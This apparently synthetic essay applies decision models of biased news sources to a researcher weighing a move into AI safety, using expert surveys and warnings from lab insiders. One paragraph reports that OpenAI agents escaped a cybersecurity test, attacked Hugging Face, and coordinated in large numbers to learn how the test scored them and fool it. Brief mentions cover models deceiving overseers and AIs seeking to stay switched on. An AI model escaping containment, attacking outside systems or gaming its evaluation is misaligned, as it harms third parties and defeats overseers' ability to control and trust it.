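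Brody and colleagues present this assumption as key to their result, but Calvert and Suen reached the same result without it. Suen's reader would stop caring about an adviser's lean if she could see the score behind his verdict. In the quantum model, no score lies behind the newspapers' verdicts, so no fuller report exists that would suit every reader. The assumption therefore replaces coarse reporting as the reason lean matters. It doesn't change the arithmetic for a single report, since each newspaper taken alone is an ordinary noisy source.

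Brody and colleagues also claim two large advantages for a reader who picks the best newspaper afresh after each report. If δ is the angle between the hypotheses, each report turns her belief p into a new belief π that satisfies

π(1 − π) = p(1 − p)cos²(δ/2)

whatever the report was. Her confidence therefore depends only on where she started and how many reports she has read, and the latest report tells her which hypothesis to favour. After three reports from even odds, in the 45-degree example, she gives 0.81 to whichever hypothesis the third one favoured. She can forget the other two. The second advantage is that her chance of an error falls exponentially with the number of reports.

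The second claim is weaker than it sounds. Brody and colleagues compare this reader with one who has only one fixed newspaper, which reports "yes" 58% of the time when hypothesis 2 is true and 47% of the time when it is false, and whose readers learn "very slowly". But if a fixed source's reports are independent, it also reduces errors exponentially, here at about half the rate. By our calculation, getting from even odds to a 5% chance of error would take about 140 well-chosen reports or about 220 from the fixed newspaper. Each step of their derivation also uses the same report probabilities, so ordinary independent newspapers with these error rates would do equally well.

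In the earlier example with scores, the woman moved to advisers who warned less and less often. Here, by contrast, even a reader who is almost certain of a false hypothesis picks a newspaper that contradicts her 15% of the time, and one contradiction is enough to change her mind. So like-minded reading entrenches a mistake only if the sources that suit very confident people almost never print bad news.

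Brody and colleagues give an example in which a reader with a prior of 0.7 has only two newspapers to choose from. The like-minded paper lowers her chance of error from 0.30 to 0.27, and the other leaves it unchanged. Yet the other paper carries nearly twice as much information by the standard measure, 0.057 against 0.031. Like Sam, it moves her beliefs a good deal without ever changing her decision. Brody and colleagues leave open whether people choose sources by chance of error or by amount of information.

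They also assume that every source is honest, meaning it mixes a true signal with unbiased noise. They warn that a newspaper that secretly sets out to mislead can use the same reading habits to push people's beliefs in any direction.

### Reading contrary evidence more closely

Brody and colleagues explain why someone would pick a like-minded source. Vaccari takes the source as given and asks how closely someone will read it. Vaccari's reader pays more attention to evidence against her view, which looks like the opposite habit.

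In his example of the two-part report, the second part is right 80% of the time, so if the reader is less than 80% sure, reading it is worth 0.8 minus her current confidence. The reader with a prior of 0.7 therefore makes the effort only when the first part, which takes no effort, contradicts her.

This makes her look biased in two ways. First, if both parts of a report agree with her, she stops after the first part and ends up 78% sure, when the whole report would have made her 93% sure. Vaccari notes that an onlooker would call this underreaction. Second, when the first part agrees with her, the unread second part would contradict it one time in three and lower her confidence to just under a half. She is right not to read it, given the effort it would take, but she will sometimes hold an opinion that the full report would have reversed.

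To keep the analysis simple, Vaccari leaves out the choice between biased sources and cites Calvert on the benefits they may offer. But a reader can easily both choose like-minded sources and check contrary evidence more strictly. A woman who consults Ralph and then checks his warnings carefully does both, and both can be good uses of her time. Unlike someone protecting an opinion, a reader with Vaccari's figures should change her mind 43% of the time when she looks closely at contrary evidence.

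## Which side of the AI risk debate a researcher should read

Suppose Dana, a machine-learning researcher, is deciding whether to move into AI safety, the field that tries to stop advanced AI from doing catastrophic harm. The state is R if AI is heading for a catastrophe that more safety work could help avert, and L if it is not. Action r is to move into safety, and action l is to stay in her present field. She gives R a probability of 5%.

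Dana thinks the danger is probably imaginary, but her like-minded sources may still be the alarmed ones. If ignoring a real danger is much worse than working on an imaginary one, 5% may already be above her action threshold, in which case she leans towards moving. If both mistakes were equally bad, her like-minded sources would be the ones that dismiss the danger.

### One belief, three reading lists

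Let ignoring a real danger be B times as bad as working on an imaginary one. Dana's action threshold is then 1/(1 + B). On the evidence scale used earlier for Suen's kind of adviser, her ideal source warns of danger whenever the score is above

t = (1 − p) / [pB + (1 − p)]

where p is her prior for R. The table is an invented example with p at 5%. Its last three columns show how much of her expected loss she avoids by following a sceptical source (cutoff 0.95), a neutral one (0.5) or an alarmed one (0.16).

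| B | Action threshold | Best cutoff | Sceptical source | Neutral source | Alarmed source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.95 | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 19 | 5% | 0.50 | 9.5% | 50% | 27% |
| 99 | 1% | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 16% |

If B is 1, Dana will stay in her field unless something changes her mind. The sceptical source warns of only 10% of real dangers, but it almost never warns of an imaginary one, so a warning from it raises her probability that the danger is real from 5% to 67%. The other two sources warn so readily that she would ignore their warnings.

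If B is 99, she will move unless something changes her mind. The alarmed source warns of 97% of real dangers and 71% of imaginary ones, so a warning raises her probability of danger only to 7%. When it doesn't warn her, which happens less often, her probability falls to 0.5%. That is below her threshold, so she can stay.

Few surveys cover risk thresholds. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) describes one that does. US national security professionals, including former under secretaries and retired senior officers, compared the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe with the risk they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership. A majority put the risk at or above what they would tolerate. Someone could give that answer whether they thought the probability of catastrophe was 2% or 60%.

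AI researchers also seem to treat the size of the risk and the need to act as separate questions. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training, publications or work experience in machine learning. 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely, but whose threshold for acting is lower still, could consistently hold both views.

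### When the other side is the better reading

Dana's best source also depends on how far she is from her threshold. Someone who gives R a probability of 25% and has a B of 99 would do best with a source whose cutoff is 0.03, but even that source would remove only 3% of her expected loss. She may as well make the move without reading first, unless she can wait for conclusive evidence.

Che and Mierendorff found that readers who lose little by waiting often do best with a source that leans against their own view. Dana can read in the evenings for a year while she keeps her job, so she probably loses little by waiting. If a safety team made her an offer that expired in a month, she would have more reason to read sources that share her view.

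But evidence may be able to settle the matter only if the danger is real. An experiment can show a model deceiving its overseers, whereas no experiment on today's models can show that their successors will be safe. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a colleague gives R a probability of 10% and has a threshold of 5%, so she would move today. She loses 1 if she moves needlessly, 19 if she ignores a real danger, and 0.19 for every year of delay. If the danger is real, a convincing demonstration will arrive after a year on average, but nothing could demonstrate safety.

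The alarmed source can't help this colleague, because it would reassure her only if it had proof of safety, which it can't get. She should read a sceptic who concedes the danger only when someone demonstrates it. If 2.4 years pass without a demonstration, her probability of danger will have fallen to 1%, and she should stay in her field. This plan has an expected loss of 0.60, compared with 0.90 if she moves at once. So when only danger can be demonstrated, even a worried reader may do best with a demanding sceptic.

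This advice depends heavily on how soon a real danger would become apparent. If a demonstration took ten years on average instead of one, a quiet year would lower the colleague's probability only from 10% to 9%, and she should move immediately. People who study these risks disagree on this point. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's report on a May and June 2026 survey of experts and skilled forecasters, found that some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before AI could kill a tenth of humanity, while others were less confident. A reader who expects such warnings can learn something from their absence, but one who expects the first serious failure to be the catastrophe itself can learn little from it.

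Being able to hedge changes the choice again. Suppose Dana, with her prior of 5% and a B of 19, can take a one-year safety fellowship and then return to her old job. If the danger is not real, she loses 0.2 instead of 1. If it is real, she loses 4 instead of 19, because she can stay in safety work. If she reads nothing, she should now take the fellowship, which has an expected loss of 0.39.

Without the fellowship, the neutral source halved Dana's loss. With it, the neutral source is useless, because she should take the fellowship whether she is warned or reassured. A warning raises her probability to 14%, and a reassurance lowers it to 1.7%. A fairly sceptical source, with a cutoff of 0.79, can persuade her to skip the fellowship and move for good, which lowers her expected loss to 0.348. A fairly alarmed one, with a cutoff of 0.20, can persuade her to stay put, which lowers it to 0.352.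 With these figures, she gains from a source on either side but not from one in the middle.

### Warnings from inside the labs

Companies that build AI have an interest in making it look safe, so a warning from one of their own people might carry the weight that Myers gave to a hawkish minister who advises against a strike. Several such warnings came in September 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of recklessly racing to build systems that they can't fully control. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on aligning AI with human values, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that he was giving his personal view and later called the risk from today's models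 low.

How much a reader should learn from Hubinger depends on which of his possible leans she allows for. His employer has reasons to play down the danger. But people who are worried about AI are more likely to choose his job, so a warning from him is less surprising than one from a sales director. Suppose an alignment researcher would issue such a warning 90% of the time if the danger is real and 60% of the time if it isn't. His warning should then raise Dana's probability that the danger is real from 5% to 7%. If a sales director would issue the warning 36% of the time if the danger is real and 4% of the time if it isn't, her warning should raise Dana's probability from 5% to 32%. By the same reasoning, Hubinger's remark that today's models pose little risk goes against his professional lean and deserves more weight than the same remark from the company's press office. But Dana's decision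 depends mostly on later models.

Dana should also check the original statements, because news reports can be coarser than the warnings they describe. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article attributes to Anthropic's safety researchers an estimate of more than 10% that AI wipes out humanity "this decade". Hubinger said "within the next decade", a period about three times as long. The summary seems to combine his percentage with Coxon's deadline.

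A company gives up almost nothing by calling for everybody to slow down, much as with the messages in Letterie and Swank's model, and a leading company might even benefit if its rivals listened. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI progress on 12 September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks this falls short because the companies could stop on their own.

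OpenAI gave stronger evidence against its own interest after its agents escaped from a cybersecurity test in July and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. It invited two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test scored them and how to fool it. OpenAI could hardly have hidden an attack on another company, but the investigators published details that a reader can assess for herself, which is more useful to her than a verdict.

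The same SMARTmania article describes video interviews in which Palisade Research, a non-profit, asked 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic about the dangers of AI. Irving compares the chance of human extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more, and calls that figure absurdly high. Palisade admits that the sample isn't representative. It approached people through its own contacts, people with something to say were more likely to agree, and members of safety teams are over-represented. It has published 12 of its 22 interviews so far.

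These people may all be sincere, so the bias here is omission. A film-maker with good contacts could find a dozen worried employees whether 5% or 80% of their colleagues shared the worry, so the number of interviews is weak evidence of opinion inside the companies. Charness and colleagues found that when sources omit evidence, a reader does best with the one that leans against the reader's own view. Someone set on staying in her field should therefore watch the interviews, because they are likely to contain whatever case there is for moving. Someone set on moving would learn more from a critic who prints the reassuring evidence and leaves out the worrying kind.

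### How far apart the experts are

Dana cannot easily skip this choice by adopting the experts' estimate, because the experts disagree widely. The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group that has asked AI researchers about the future of the technology since 2016. In its 2023 survey, 1,321 researchers gave a probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median was 5% and the mean was 16%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

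AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median answer to the same question was 10% and the mean 18%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Only about one in ten of those invited replied, and AI Impacts thinks that the leading AI companies are under-represented because their staff now publish less at the conferences from which it drew its sample. The answers predate the events of 2026 by more than a year, so the median may have moved again.

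Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, reports that a quarter of the researchers in this survey put the risk at 1% or less and another quarter at 25% or more, and asks what a non-expert is supposed to do with such numbers. She can compare them with her threshold for acting. If it is 1%, about three quarters of the researchers' estimates would justify acting, and the disagreement hardly matters to her. If it is 10%, about half would. A commenter on the article wrote that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar policies, which is true if someone's threshold is below 2% but not if it is 10%.

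The table gives the best cutoff for a reader who shares the belief of the researcher at each quartile of the survey. We calculated the cutoffs using the same invented stakes as before.

| Probability of catastrophe | B = 1 | B = 19 | B = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (lower quartile) | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 10% (median) | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| 25% (upper quartile) | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

If the two mistakes are equally bad, all three readers should choose sceptical sources, even the one who thinks the chance of catastrophe is one in four. If ignoring the danger is 99 times as bad as the other mistake, none of them should choose sceptical sources.

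Estimates also depend on what counts as a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely it is that, by 2100, an AI-related disaster will kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median estimate was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The probabilities are much higher for smaller disasters. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* reports a survey of 272 experts that put the chance of mass casualties or losses above $100 billion by 2030 at 21.5% from dangerous AI capabilities alone.

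If Dana adopted the two conditional medians, gave slow and rapid progress equal chances and kept a threshold of 5%, her probability would be 6%, and she would move. Reliable news that progress was slow would lower it to 2%, and she would stay. So a source on the pace of AI development may be worth more to her than another estimate of the chance of doom. She would want the source most likely to report a slowdown if there is one, provided she would believe the report.

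The public argument about whether AI will kill everyone also hides that the debate has more than two sides. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that when the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI, it found little sign of a fixation on existential risk. In an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews, more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to an AI-caused catastrophe this century. But Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 38% saw malicious use by people as the main danger of the next ten years, and 28% chose economic and political upheaval. The result on like-minded sources concerns questions with two possible answers, but a researcher choosing between work on rogue AI, misuse and inequality has at least four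 options, including none of them.

In a newspaper poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts, summarised in Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the risk of a catastrophe before 2050 at 60–80%. Others thought the risk low and the evidence for it very weak, and a third group said that nobody knows enough to make an estimate. Someone in that third group can still use the models a little, because to choose a side she only needs to judge whether the probability is above or below her threshold.

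### What researchers know and what they like to read

We would expect researchers who mostly read their own side to fall into camps that each know their own arguments best. Field found something like this, with one cluster of respondents seeing AI as a tool that people can control and the other seeing it as an agent that people may be unable to control. The first cluster knew less about AI safety ideas, while the second knew slightly less about the technical side of machine learning.

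Some ideas that matter a good deal to the debate were among the least familiar. One is instrumental convergence, the argument that an advanced AI will pursue certain subgoals, such as staying switched on, whatever its final goal is. Only 21% of respondents knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Among people who knew about "scalable oversight", methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, compared with 41% of the others.

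Field suspects that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. Another possible explanation, based on the models, is that people well below their threshold see no reason to read about a danger that won't change their plans. Some people may also have read more because they were already worried. Familiarity with instrumental convergence accounts for only about 5% of the variation in whether respondents thought the risks overstated. The sample also included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that supported the study.

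Field also gave each respondent one of four short passages at random. Three were warnings about powerful technology, by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a news story that didn't mention extinction. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not clearly enough to rule out chance, and Field suggests that people may have been defensive. A reader who expected an alarming passage would also shift only slightly, without being defensive. For example, the alarmed source's usual warning moves Dana from 5% to 7%, which wouldn't show on a five-point scale. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 for each passage, so the experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

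Gates and Burns (2022), in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, gave about 28 researchers with recent machine-learning conference papers the same eight introductions to AI safety, in a set order. The researchers rated how much they liked each one, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was. They preferred technical pieces by other machine-learning researchers, with Jacob Steinhardt's *More is Different for AI* first. Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard and Joe Carlsmith's talk on power-seeking AI came last. The researchers often complained that pieces were too philosophical or speculative, or appealed too much to fear.

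Some readers of *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling* on the forum LessWrong pointed out that the favourite piece contains little argument for catastrophic risk, and that the researchers were never asked whether any piece had changed their minds. If so, the ratings may reflect how well each text matched the researchers' views more than how much it could help them decide. Trust could also have affected the ratings, since the researchers knew who had written each piece. One commenter proposed repeating the study with the authors' names swapped, which would help separate the effects of trust and agreement.

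None of the studies discussed here observed AI researchers choosing what to read. Field assigned passages at random, Gates and Burns gave everybody the same list, and the surveys of risk estimates recorded only opinions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) comes closest, because it reports the views of people who chose to attend an event at Harvard. Before the event, the audience put the chance of extinction or severe loss of power at 50.5% on average, about three times the mean in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. This fits a preference for like-minded company, but the audience weren't a sample of researchers, they answered a slightly different question, and nobody asked the people who stayed away. So there is no good evidence about whether AI researchers choose their sources as the models recommend.

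### Objections

Dana largely doesn't need other people's verdicts on the main arguments about AI risk, because the arguments are public and she can read them in full. If she can judge an argument on its merits, the writer's lean shouldn't matter to her, just as an adviser's cutoff stops mattering once the woman with the job offer sees his score. Gates and Burns estimated that their eight introductions would take three and a half hours, which is little time for someone about to change her career. Dana should read the best case on each side and choose by quality.

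But the arguments rest partly on evidence the researcher can't inspect, such as how models behave inside the companies that build them, so she has to take someone's word for it. Even a detailed argument can leave things out. And few people read the arguments in full. A policy adviser with one afternoon, or a student listening to a podcast, comes away with something close to a verdict, and a source's leaning matters most for such readers.

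A second difficulty is that nobody knows how reliable these sources are. The models assume that Dana knows how often each one warns in each state, but no forecaster has a record on human extinction. As with the adviser whose cutoff was unknown, a warning from a source that is equally likely to be the sceptical one or the alarmed one would barely change her opinion. She should prefer writers whose outlook she knows, as Sethi and Yildiz advise, even if they disagree with her. She should also be wary of trusting those who agree with her, since without feedback she would be judging them by her own opinion.

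A researcher can get some feedback from forecasts that can be checked sooner than those about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, but this didn't count because both were already on sale. By 2030 it will be clear which forecasters were too confident about this question, which will give her some, though weak, evidence about their judgement of extinction risk.

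If Dana has time to study both sides' arguments properly, she should do that rather than choose one. Reading only their verdicts would help her less, because a sceptic and an alarmist who each say what she expected will leave her about where she started.

Asking a chatbot to sum up the debate takes even less effort, but it hides the disagreement. Kauk put the 2023 survey question to 241 language models, and the middle 90% gave estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%, with a median of 10%. The human experts' estimates varied five times as much. Kauk thinks the models probably echo published polls and other human writing. A typical model that costs $0.03 per million input tokens (the small chunks of text that developers charge for) put the risk at 7%, and one that costs $16 put it at 13%. A reader with a threshold of 10% could therefore get opposite advice from a cheap chatbot and an expensive one.

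B already depends on how much difference Dana can make, which answers the last objection, that one researcher's choice hardly matters. Suppose a catastrophe is a million times as bad for her as a wasted career move. If her work would reduce its probability by one in 10,000 when the danger is real, staying put is 99 times as bad as moving for nothing. If her work would reduce it by one in 50,000, the factor is 19, and if by one in 500,000, it is 1. These are the three rows of the first table, so how useful Dana thinks her work would be can determine whether she should read the alarmed, the neutral or the sceptical source. If she could reduce the probability by less than one in a million, she should stay in her field even if she were certain of the danger, and no source would be worth consulting for this decision.

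People may be even less sure about how much one researcher can achieve than about the chance of catastrophe. With these stakes and a prior of 5%, Dana should move only if she can reduce the probability by more than one in 50,000. So she might learn more from reading about whether safety research works than from either side on whether AI will kill us all.
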